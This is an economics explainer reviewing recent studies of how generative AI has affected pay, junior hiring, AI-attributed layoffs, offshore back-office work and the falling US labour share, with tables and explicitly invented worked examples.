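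Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay, even for people who used them daily, said they saved more than an hour a day, or had a chatbot and training from their employer. None of the 11 occupations had a significant change in pay, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Among users, 97.7% also said AI had not affected their earnings.

The 2025 version of the paper reported that chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average, with weak pass-through to wages, and it ruled out effects on earnings above 1%. The 2026 version also finds no effect on earnings, but it rules out only effects above 2%. Its abstract and main text no longer include the 3% figure or the claim of weak pass-through, and instead emphasise that employers reorganised tasks before changing pay or hours.

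The data provide little support for the claim of weak pass-through. Suppose users saved 3% of their time and all of it became extra value added. Based on the studies that Card and colleagues reviewed, their pay would then rise by about 0.1–0.5%, and based on the patent study, by about 1%. An estimate that rules out only effects above 2% is consistent with any of these raises, and with no raise at all. Danish employers may have shared the gains from AI about as generously as companies shared earlier gains, though users clearly did not receive the whole 3%.

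This explanation fits less well for the people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Saving an hour out of eight raises output per hour by about 14%, which would mean a 5% raise at the rate found in the patent study. These people may have used AI only on some days, or misjudged the time they saved, as the developers in METR's trial did.

The earnings of AI users who changed occupation did grow more than those of other Danish workers, by 12 percentage points. Users were more likely than non-users to have switched since ChatGPT's release, often into IT support or clerical work. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that AI helps people enter better-paid occupations by supplying expertise they lack. But the comparison group is everyone who had a job, including people who didn't switch, and people often switch because the new job pays more. The higher average pay of the new occupations explains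 only about 3 of the 12 points.

### Effects that reach users and non-users alike

Comparing users with non-users can't detect an effect that both groups share. If AI makes accountants less scarce and pay falls by 3% for users and non-users alike, the measured effect is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept".

They give several reasons to think that any effect shared by users and non-users was small. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did no better or worse than non-users elsewhere, and 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. The 11 occupations' combined share of all Danish hours and earnings stayed at 20%. In their model of the labour market, AI use also affects non-users only if it first changes pay or employment among users or at workplaces that adopt it, and they found no such changes.

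These checks make a large shared effect unlikely, but they could miss a small one. If pay in the 11 occupations had fallen by 2% relative to the rest of the economy, their share of total earnings would have dropped only from 20% to about 19.7%. Workers can't easily tell whether this year's raise would have been larger without AI. The model also leaves out employers who hire less because of what they expect AI to do later.

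### Falling relative pay in exposed US occupations

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) looks for changes in the pay of whole occupations, which the Danish comparison could not detect. The study covers US office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services, and measures an occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up. It tests whether pay after 2022 grew more slowly in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones within the same industry or company.

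The data came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and from Revelio, a database built from online professional profiles and job advertisements. The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

| Outcome | Change since 2022, high against low exposure |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage of all employees, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
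| Starting pay, all new positions, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions, 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions, 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions, 2026 | −1.8%, not significant |
| Employment, 2025 | No detectable change |

These are relative changes, so they don't mean anyone took a pay cut. If pay rose by 10% in the less exposed occupation and by 5% in the more exposed one, the relative change would be −4.5%. The overall fall in starting pay is larger than the fall at any level of seniority, which suggests that some of it comes from a different mix of positions or from differences between the samples.

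Junior staff of all ages were affected, and the largest estimate was for those over 40. The yearly rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved directly to another employer also fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Moves into long-term non-employment did not clearly change. Azar and colleagues conclude that exposed workers have fewer good alternatives, which gives their employers more power to set wages.

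They illustrate this with a standard formula for the gap between what a worker adds and what the worker is paid:

gap as a fraction of pay = 1 ÷ (2 × η)

Here η is the percentage fall in the departure rate when pay rises by 1%. If few people leave when pay is low, η is small and the employer can keep a larger gap. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, η fell from 5.16 before ChatGPT to 2.95 afterwards, so the implied gap grew from 9.7% to 17.0% of pay. With that larger gap, a worker would have to become about 6.6% more valuable for pay to stay the same. The formula omits factors such as bargaining and non-pay benefits, and Azar and colleagues don't treat the result as a measurement of what employers keep.

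The study's main weakness is that it measures how exposed occupations are to AI, not how much workers use it. Anything else that hurt the same occupations after 2022, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, could look like an effect of AI. The study compares occupations within the same company and year, which removes shocks that hit the whole company, and adjusts for how easily each job can be done from home. But a shock that hit only certain occupations could still affect the results. This matters because in the Danish data, early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

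The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the average fall after 2022 was 4.6%, but only about 1.3% without the statistical weights that make high- and low-exposure occupations more comparable.

Workers who list AI skills on their profiles have starting pay 8–9% higher than others in the same kind of job at the same company in the same city. As in Denmark, these workers might have earned more anyway. Even if the skills themselves raise pay, a few workers can earn a premium while the going rate for their occupation falls.

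The first version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), examined wage structure inside companies, using about 450 million US positions held by 138 million workers. It relied mainly on an earlier edition of the Revelio data, so it isn't independent confirmation. Azar and colleagues found that, relative to the least exposed fifth of companies, starting pay fell by 4.5% at all the others and by 7.7% at the most exposed fifth. The fall was 6.3% for junior positions and 5.9% for mid-level ones, while senior pay held steady.

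Revelio observes some salaries and predicts the rest from details such as job title, employer and location, so part of the measured fall could come from the prediction model. But advertised pay, which needs no prediction, also fell in the 2026 version. Exposed companies had also begun hiring less-educated people for junior and mid-level positions, which lowers average starting pay even if pay for similar people stays the same. But adjusting for education and experience in the 2026 version barely changed the result.

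### Can the Danish and US findings both be true?

AI could lower the going rate for an occupation without changing the pay gap between colleagues who use it and those who don't. The Danish study would then find almost no effect on pay, while the US study would find a fall. New hires would probably see the change first, because an employer can offer the next clerk less without cutting anyone's salary. The estimated fall in US starting pay also kept growing until 2026, well after the Danish records end.

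But timing can't explain the whole difference. The US estimate for all employees had already reached −6.7% in 2024. If pay in the 11 Danish occupations had fallen that much relative to the rest of the economy, their share of total earnings would have dropped from 20% to about 18.9%, which would have been hard to miss.

Either AI lowered pay more in the United States than in Denmark, or something else lowered pay in US occupations exposed to AI. The first explanation is plausible because collective agreements cover about 81% of Danish workers and often set minimum pay. The second is plausible because the US study doesn't observe who uses AI. For now, the Danish finding that AI users' pay didn't rise faster than their colleagues' is better established than the claim that AI has lowered pay in whole occupations.

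### Time, workload and monitoring

Workers could also take their share of the gain as free time, but few Danish users do. When asked how they used the time AI saved, 85% said they did other tasks and about 30% said they did more of the same task. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. A 3% saving is 72 minutes in a 40-hour week, and most users spend that time doing more work for the same pay.

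AI has given some users new tasks, but those who took them on got no detectable raise. Even at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training, 12% of users said chatbots had added to their workload, and 8% had new tasks. Where employers promoted AI, about 17% had new tasks. About 35% of the new tasks were checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. One in ten teachers who didn't use chatbots also had extra work, mostly from dealing with their students' use of AI.

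Doing more work for the same pay isn't always a loss for workers. About 46% of users at workplaces without any AI initiative said that chatbots improved the quality of their work. Humlum and Vestergaard raise the possibility that some workers accept unchanged pay because AI makes their job easier or more interesting. Pay records can't show how much that benefit would be worth to them.

AI can also bring closer monitoring. Support software records how long each chat takes, and programming tools count each developer's pull requests, so managers can turn an average gain into a target for everyone. The software company that He and colleagues studied had a target for pull requests. Someone who has to work harder to meet such a target is worse off, even if their salary and hours stay the same. Workers who have access to these records could also use them to show that they deserve a raise.

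### Why pay may lag behind output

The timing of pay negotiations doesn't explain the result well. Most of the Danish workers negotiate pay once a year, so a gain in February may not affect anyone's salary until the following winter, but two years should include about two rounds of negotiation. Rigid pay systems don't explain the result well either. Danish teachers mostly have centrally negotiated pay, while software developers and marketing staff usually negotiate with their own employer, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between them.

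Employers can't reward output they don't observe. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. A clerk who finishes a report twenty minutes early with a private chatbot account may prefer not to mention it, since they would probably be given more work. Unobserved gains can't be the full explanation, because workers whose employers encouraged and provided AI didn't get raises either.

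When the employer supplies the AI, a worker may visibly produce more without gaining bargaining power. Suppose a clerk processes 50 invoices a day alone and 60 with the company's system. A rival without the system would get only 50 from the clerk, so it has no reason to offer more than before. If every company has the system, each may value clerks more but also need fewer of them to process the same number of invoices. The clerk's pay is more likely to rise if good users of the system are scarce, or if the clerk knows things that would be expensive to teach a replacement.

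There may also be little money to share yet. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks in Denmark involved building AI into existing procedures, which produces nothing to sell at first. Baslandze and colleagues calculated a 0.6% gain in US revenue per employee for 2025. If value added rose by the same percentage and companies shared it at the rates Card and colleagues found, someone earning $60,000 would earn $18–54 more a year.

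## Who loses work, and what does it cost them?

If AI has already reduced office employment in the US, it has mainly affected young people looking for their first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, with occupations divided into fifths by AI exposure. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people employed in the more exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 21 (19%) fewer than if their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations.

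Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth, so the study finds no general loss of jobs.

The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people. The rate at which people left their jobs, by quitting or being dismissed, fell after 2022. Among young workers, it fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Mass dismissals would have raised the rate in exposed occupations.

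The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its AI model, Claude, as automating or augmenting. Employment of 22–25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where automating use was one standard deviation higher. Augmenting use had no significant effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers in their forties.

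Base pay changed little. Young people's starting pay had no clear relationship with AI exposure, which conflicts with the 10.8% relative fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues found. ADP's figures come from actual payrolls, while some of Azar and colleagues' salaries are predictions, which is another reason to doubt that AI has already cut pay by that much. However, base pay excludes bonuses and commissions.

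### Why the headline figure changed

The study's 19% gap is a raw comparison, and on that measure the gap has grown by four points from 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions reported gaps of 13%, using data to July 2025, and 16%, using data to September 2025. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 19% because they are adjusted for anything that affected a whole company, such as a fall in orders, by comparing occupations within the same company and month.

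Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise the raw figure because it requires no modelling choices. The within-company estimate has also become less reliable. About 30% of the sample has no job title, and the researchers have since filled in many missing occupations and improved how they match occupations to exposure scores. Under the sample rules of the August 2025 version, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth has shrunk from about 11% to about 5%, which is not statistically significant. For the next fifth, it has grown from 10% to about 12%. The raw figure is easier to understand, but it does less to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

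### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explain the pattern better. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release and just as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates.

They add that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The number aged 22–25 falls by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

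Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It also appears among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work at more similar ages. A Census Bureau study by Tucker found a 12.4% decline for 22–24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

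In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded to critics that the within-company decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start is more plausible for an AI effect anyway, because ChatGPT's business version went on sale only in August 2023.

During the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations also rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

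The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points, significant only at the 10% level |
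| All three | −8.0 points, not significant |

Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in junior hiring than the table suggests. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Tested separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires. When they were tested together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same test on ADP's payrolls and got the opposite result. The first study uses online profiles and defines juniors by role, while the second uses payrolls and defines them by age, and either difference could have affected the results.

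Adjusting for education halves the gap, so part of it may come from something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at work that people learn from textbooks, this adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extends to workers up to age 30, so experience seems to protect people without degrees less well. That matters for back offices, where many clerical jobs don't require a degree.

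The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's data, compared with only 2 in the government's American Community Survey. But in professional, information and financial services, which employ many back-office workers, it was above 20 points in both sources. The fall in young people's hiring for such jobs is therefore fairly well established, while AI may account for anywhere from a small part to most of it.

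### How large a loss could other studies have missed?

Several studies find no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen asked how large a loss those results could hide. Employed Americans aged 18–64 spend 4.1–6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and report that it saves them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. In the period that one of these studies covers, an hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours. If employers turned all of that time into job cuts, employment would change by

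Δln L = −0.36 × h

where L is employment in an occupation and h is the fraction of its hours that people spend using AI. In an occupation where h is 15%, about 5% of jobs would disappear.

Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale University and found that its confidence interval includes responses as large as 0.39. So the study could have found no significant effect even if employers had cut employment to match every hour saved. Among roughly 150 million workers, a loss of 1.4–2.2% would be two to three million jobs.

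The data are also consistent with no loss. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to measured exposure and that all occupations respond alike. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher in summer 2026 than in earlier summers. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in work for graduates. But office jobs could decline without raising the unemployment rate, because a graduate who wanted an accounting job and now works in a café counts as employed.

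### When the company grows

A company that adopts AI may grow enough to replace the jobs that AI takes over. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, using US CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They identified what each company used AI for and matched those uses to its employees' tasks. To separate cause from effect, they compared companies that usually recruit from different universities. When a company's usual universities began to produce more AI specialists, the company could adopt AI more cheaply, whatever its other prospects.

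The effect on an occupation depended on how many of its tasks AI could do. A customer-service chatbot can do most of an agent's job, so the employer needs fewer agents. Software that files expense reports takes over one task and leaves the employee more time for the rest. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of its company's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A similar rise in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks increased the share by about 7.5%.

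Companies that adopted AI also grew faster in revenue, profit and employment. Hampole and colleagues found that, after accounting for this growth, highly paid occupations exposed to AI slightly increased their share of total employment.

Back-office workers did worse than this average. Business, financial and engineering occupations were the worst affected. Their shares of employment fell by nearly 2% over five years. An invoice clerk who does little except match invoices also has few other tasks to move to. Restrepo warns that the growth may also come at the expense of clerks at rival firms.

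Employers can also keep a job but change its tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) examined a sample of 9.4 million US job advertisements and found that the work employers advertised had become less exposed to AI. From late 2023, shifts in which jobs employers advertised explained 52% of this decline, and changes in tasks within similar jobs explained 39.5%.

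### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that employers announce. It collects company statements, press reports and official notices, and records the reason each employer gives. US employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 20,992 of them, or 28%, to AI (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of the total. In the same months of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5% of the total (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

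These figures count announced cuts, and a few large companies can dominate a month. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, although the technology had hardly changed. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, so its plan probably accounts for much of the national total. The plan will take years to carry out and will affect factories and warehouses more than offices.

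The count is also small compared with ordinary turnover. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so 21,000 is a little over 1% of that total.

Employers who blame layoffs on AI may not be giving the real reason. Brookings, a US think tank, points out in an analysis that a chief executive would rather credit AI than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. But there is rarely direct proof that a particular employer has done this.

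More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect of AI on employment, which is indirect evidence against job losses. ADP's payrolls also show no rise in departures from jobs exposed to AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

A specific explanation for job cuts is easier to check than a vague reference to "AI efficiency". Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that a company's plan must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). If a bank says it needs 40 fewer analysts because AI will clear false sanctions matches, outsiders can later ask who clears those matches.

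Challenger's count can also be too low, because it leaves out vacancies that companies never advertise, jobs they don't refill when someone quits, and cuts by employers who would rather not mention AI.

### What a dismissed clerk loses

Dismissed workers lose pay while they look for work, and often for years afterwards because the next job pays less. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed US men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Over twenty years they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both figures give less weight to later losses.

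US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so the lower figure fits better. A bookkeeper earning the median $50,670 would lose about $71,000, or about $142,000 in a deep recession. Three months' severance pay would cover less than a fifth of the $71,000.

The estimate is rough, partly because the study followed men and most bookkeepers are women. A clerk may also recover more easily than a factory worker in a one-factory town, because clerical jobs are not especially concentrated in particular places, according to Brookings. However, the clerk's next employer can buy the same AI. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, which can force people into work where their old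 skills are worth less.

At the invented company with 100 clerks, the twenty who left had earned about $55,000 each before benefits. If each lost 1.4 years' earnings, they would lose about $1.5m in total. The company saves $1.2m a year after paying for the AI, so about 15 months of savings would compensate all twenty. US federal law doesn't require the company to pay them severance.

People a company never hires get no severance and usually no unemployment benefit. The closest evidence on their losses comes from people who finish their education in a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap closed within ten years. If the gap closes evenly, the total loss is a little under half a year's pay, or about $20,000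 for someone who would have started on $45,000. That is much less than the dismissed bookkeeper's loss, but many more people may bear it. The loss could also last longer than it does after a recession, because jobs lost to AI may not return.

### When the clerk and the owner live in different countries

Many people who do back-office work for US and European companies live in India, the Philippines or Poland. Industry associations counted about 5.8 million workers in India's technology and business-services industry in the year to March 2025. They counted about 1.8 million in the Philippine industry and more than 450,000 in Poland's business-service centres in 2024. These totals also include programmers, consultants and people who serve local clients.

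When AI takes over some outsourced back-office work, the contract determines who gains first. If a US insurer pays a company in Manila for each hour of claims processing, the insurer gains because it pays for fewer hours. If the insurer pays for each claim, the Manila company keeps the saving until the insurer negotiates a lower price.

Many banks instead own their service centres. Suppose a British bank's centre in Chennai employs 1,000 clerks at $15,000 a year each, and the bank pays the centre its costs plus 15%, a common kind of arrangement for tax purposes. AI from a US supplier, which charges $1m a year, then lets 800 clerks do the same work.

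| Invented figures, $m a year | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' pay in India | 15.00 | 12.00 | −3.00 |
| AI fee to the US supplier | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Centre's profit in India | 2.25 | 1.95 | −0.30 |
| Total cost to the British bank | 17.25 | 14.95 | −2.30 |

India loses $3.3m of income, of which $2.3m becomes profit in Britain and $1m becomes revenue for the US supplier. India's taxable profit also falls, because the centre's profit is set as a percentage of its costs. A study of British workers would find no job losses, although the bank's higher profit would slightly reduce Britain's labour share.

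Low wages give offshore workers some protection from automation, because an AI system that costs less than a clerk in London may cost more than a clerk in Chennai. Polish clerks have less of this protection because they earn more than Indian ones. But companies tend to send their most standardised work abroad, and AI can do that work most easily.

There is still little clear evidence that AI has caused job losses in these countries. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest technology-services company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its workforce, but its chief executive denied that AI was the reason. As in the United States, slower hiring would be harder to see than layoffs. A client that lets an outsourcing contract expire doesn't have to announce a job cut in its own country, even if hundreds of people in Manila or Kraków lose their jobs.

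## Has labour's share of income fallen because of AI?

AI can't have caused most of the fall in the US labour share, because most of it happened before office workers had language models. In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8% of the income that US businesses produced, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. But Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out in a speech that the share had stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

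The table combines the Bureau's figures reported in Scheid's *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (2026), Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The last row comes from the Bureau's November release.

| Period | US labour share |
|---|---|
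| Highest quarter, end of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Average, 1980s | 62.4% |
| Average, 1990s | 61.7% |
| Most quarters since 2010 | about 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 55.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8%, since revised up |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The most recent figures are inexact because revisions can be about as large as the change from one quarter to the next. In June 2026, Scheid gave the latest share as 54.1%, but by October the figure for that quarter was 53.6%. The Bureau had put the second quarter's share at 52.8%, but in November it called the third quarter's 53.0% the lowest on record, so it must have raised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0%.

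### Business income and national income

This figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76% of US gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. Headlines, including the one on Phillips's article, often wrongly call the figure the workers' share of national income.

Including households would lower the labour share, because national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves. This imaginary rent counts as income, but almost none of it is pay. Including government would raise the share, because the accounts value most government services at their cost, which is largely staff pay.

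A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is all income from production in the country. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), down from the 50.4% DiSalvo and York reported for the previous quarter. The year 2026 is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

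The broader measure counts none of self-employed people's income as pay, so it falls when a salaried bookkeeper becomes a freelancer, even if the work and the money stay the same. The Bureau's series includes an estimate for the self-employed. Both measures are at record lows, so the fall doesn't depend on which one we use.

### Do the gains predate AI?

Gregory Daco, an economist at EY-Parthenon, attributes recent productivity growth to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and more cautious hiring after the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer companies, Roytburg reports.

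The productivity figures mostly support Barr. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but no faster than the average since 1947. Barr also said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

Other economists think AI has played a larger role. James Knightley of the bank ING told Scheid that AI has allowed many companies to delay or reduce hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, notes that output has been growing much faster than hours worked. It lists early effects of AI among the possible reasons, along with other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. Neither estimates how much AI has contributed.

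Inflation explains much of the steep fall in early 2026. By definition,

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

so the percentage change in the share is roughly the growth in pay minus the growth in productivity minus the growth in prices. For the business sector including farms, the Bureau's September release gives these annual rates:

| | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Price of output | Implied change in labour share |
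|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 as a whole | +4.5% | +2.2% | +2.4% | −0.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +2.0% | +0.6% | +4.7% | −3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +2.4% | +1.2% | +7.4% | −6.2% |

Labour's share fell at an annual rate of 6.2%, or about 1.5% in one quarter, from 53.6% to 52.8%. It fell mainly because companies' prices rose much faster than pay, during what Roytburg describes as a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. If AI had caused the fall by letting companies produce more with the same staff, productivity should have grown quickly, but it grew slowly that quarter.

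Richard Audoly, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Scheid that labour's share would recover only if wages caught up with both productivity and inflation. In the third quarter of 2026, companies appeared to keep the gains instead. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and labour cost per unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

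Audoly and colleagues found that labour's share has fallen since the pandemic because it fell within industries, as it did after earlier recessions, and not because industries with low labour shares grew. Audoly added that the share seems to be falling across all industries. This is weak evidence against office AI as the main cause, since finance and information use far more of it than construction or restaurants do, but every industry has some back-office work.

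We can also estimate a rough upper limit on AI's contribution. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues thought AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, and they expected another 1.8% in 2026. Counting all of the first gain and half of the second gives 1.5% through mid-2026. If workers had received none of this, the labour share would have fallen by 1.5% of its level, or about 0.8 percentage points. The actual fall between early 2025 and mid-2026 was 2.5 points before the latest revision, so AI would explain about a third of it at most.

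The ceiling would be higher if AI has also weakened workers' bargaining position, as the US study by Azar and colleagues suggests, or if the companies that sell AI have earned enough profit to affect the national total. It would be lower if executives overestimate what AI does for them.

### Where the rest of the income went

A lower labour share doesn't necessarily mean that owners receive more. Long (2026) raises this objection in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. Long compares how fast different kinds of income grew between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, without adjusting for inflation.

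| Kind of income | Growth, 2015–2026 |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Rental income, including homeowners' imaginary rent | 92% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Dividends and interest paid by companies | 52% |
| Profits that companies did not pay out as dividends | 168% |

Long concludes that much of the non-wage income went to households and the government, and that companies kept most of the growth in profits for investment instead of paying it to shareholders.

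Rising rents can't explain much of the fall in the Bureau's series, which leaves out owner-occupied housing. Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and tariffs, are a better explanation, because the series counts them as income that doesn't go to workers.

The categories of income differ in size, so growth rates alone don't show how much each contributed to the shift. Long cites after-tax profits of 12.4% of GDP. If profits had grown only as fast as wages since 2015, they would be about 9.8% of today's GDP, so their faster growth added 2.6 percentage points to their share. The same calculation for taxes on production gives about 0.7 points, assuming they are about 7% of GDP. Long is right that part of the shift went to the government, but several times as much went to owners.

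The objection about retained profits is mistaken because a company's profit belongs to its owners whether the company pays it out as a dividend or keeps it and becomes more valuable. Retained profits may pay for equipment that raises wages later, but they aren't income for workers now.

The national accounts also don't count share buybacks as dividends, so money that companies spend on buybacks stays in the "retained" category. Under this rule, £2.5bn of the £3.7bn that Barclays announced for its shareholders for 2025 would count as retained. Part of the 168% growth may therefore be money that shareholders have already received.

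### Depreciation and the self-employed

Depreciation would make a stronger objection, but Long doesn't discuss it. The Bureau derives its measure of output from GDP, which includes depreciation, so replacing clerks with short-lived servers can lower labour's official share even if owners gain nothing.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 100 |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 58 |
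| Depreciation | 12 | 15 |
| Left for owners and taxes | 28 | 27 |
| Labour share before depreciation | 60% | 58% |
| Labour share after depreciation | 68.2% | 68.2% |

In this example, the official share falls by two points even though owners and the government receive less than before. But depreciation can't fully explain the actual fall, because national accounts measure corporate profits after subtracting depreciation, and those profits still grew much faster than wages.

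The return on capital at nonfinancial companies was also above historical norms through early 2026, according to Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, whom Phillips quotes. He found that it had moved to a higher level around the pandemic. A return that stays high suggests that equipment is scarce, as in the task model without extra capital, or that companies face little competition. The timing of the increase also points to the pandemic more than to AI.

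Self-employed people's income is also hard to classify, because it mixes pay for work with profit. The Bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector and counts the rest as non-labour income. Suppose a lawyer on a salary of $300,000 becomes a partner in a firm and earns the same amount for 2,000 hours of work. If employees in the sector average $50 an hour, the Bureau counts $100,000 as labour income and $200,000 as non-labour income. The labour share falls even though the lawyer does the same work for the same money.

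Such changes explain part of the long decline, but according to Barr's speech, a downward trend remains after economists adjust for them. The Bureau's figures for nonfinancial corporations avoid most of the problem because they exclude unincorporated businesses. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, these companies' labour cost per unit of output rose by 0.4%, while their profit per unit rose by 17.8%. Income moved from workers to owners here too, though these figures don't show why.

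### Comparing the same industry in different states

National figures can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed in the same years. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) tries to isolate AI's effect by comparing US industries that employ different mixes of staff in different states. It is the most direct test so far of whether AI lowers the labour share.

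They first measured how exposed each industry in each state was to AI before the pandemic. An industry's exposure in a state is the average exposure of its occupations, weighted by the number of people in each. For example, suppose claims clerks make up 30% of insurance staff in one state and 10% in another. If AI could handle 60% of a clerk's tasks and 20% of everyone else's, the industry's exposure is 0.32 in the first state and 0.24 in the second.

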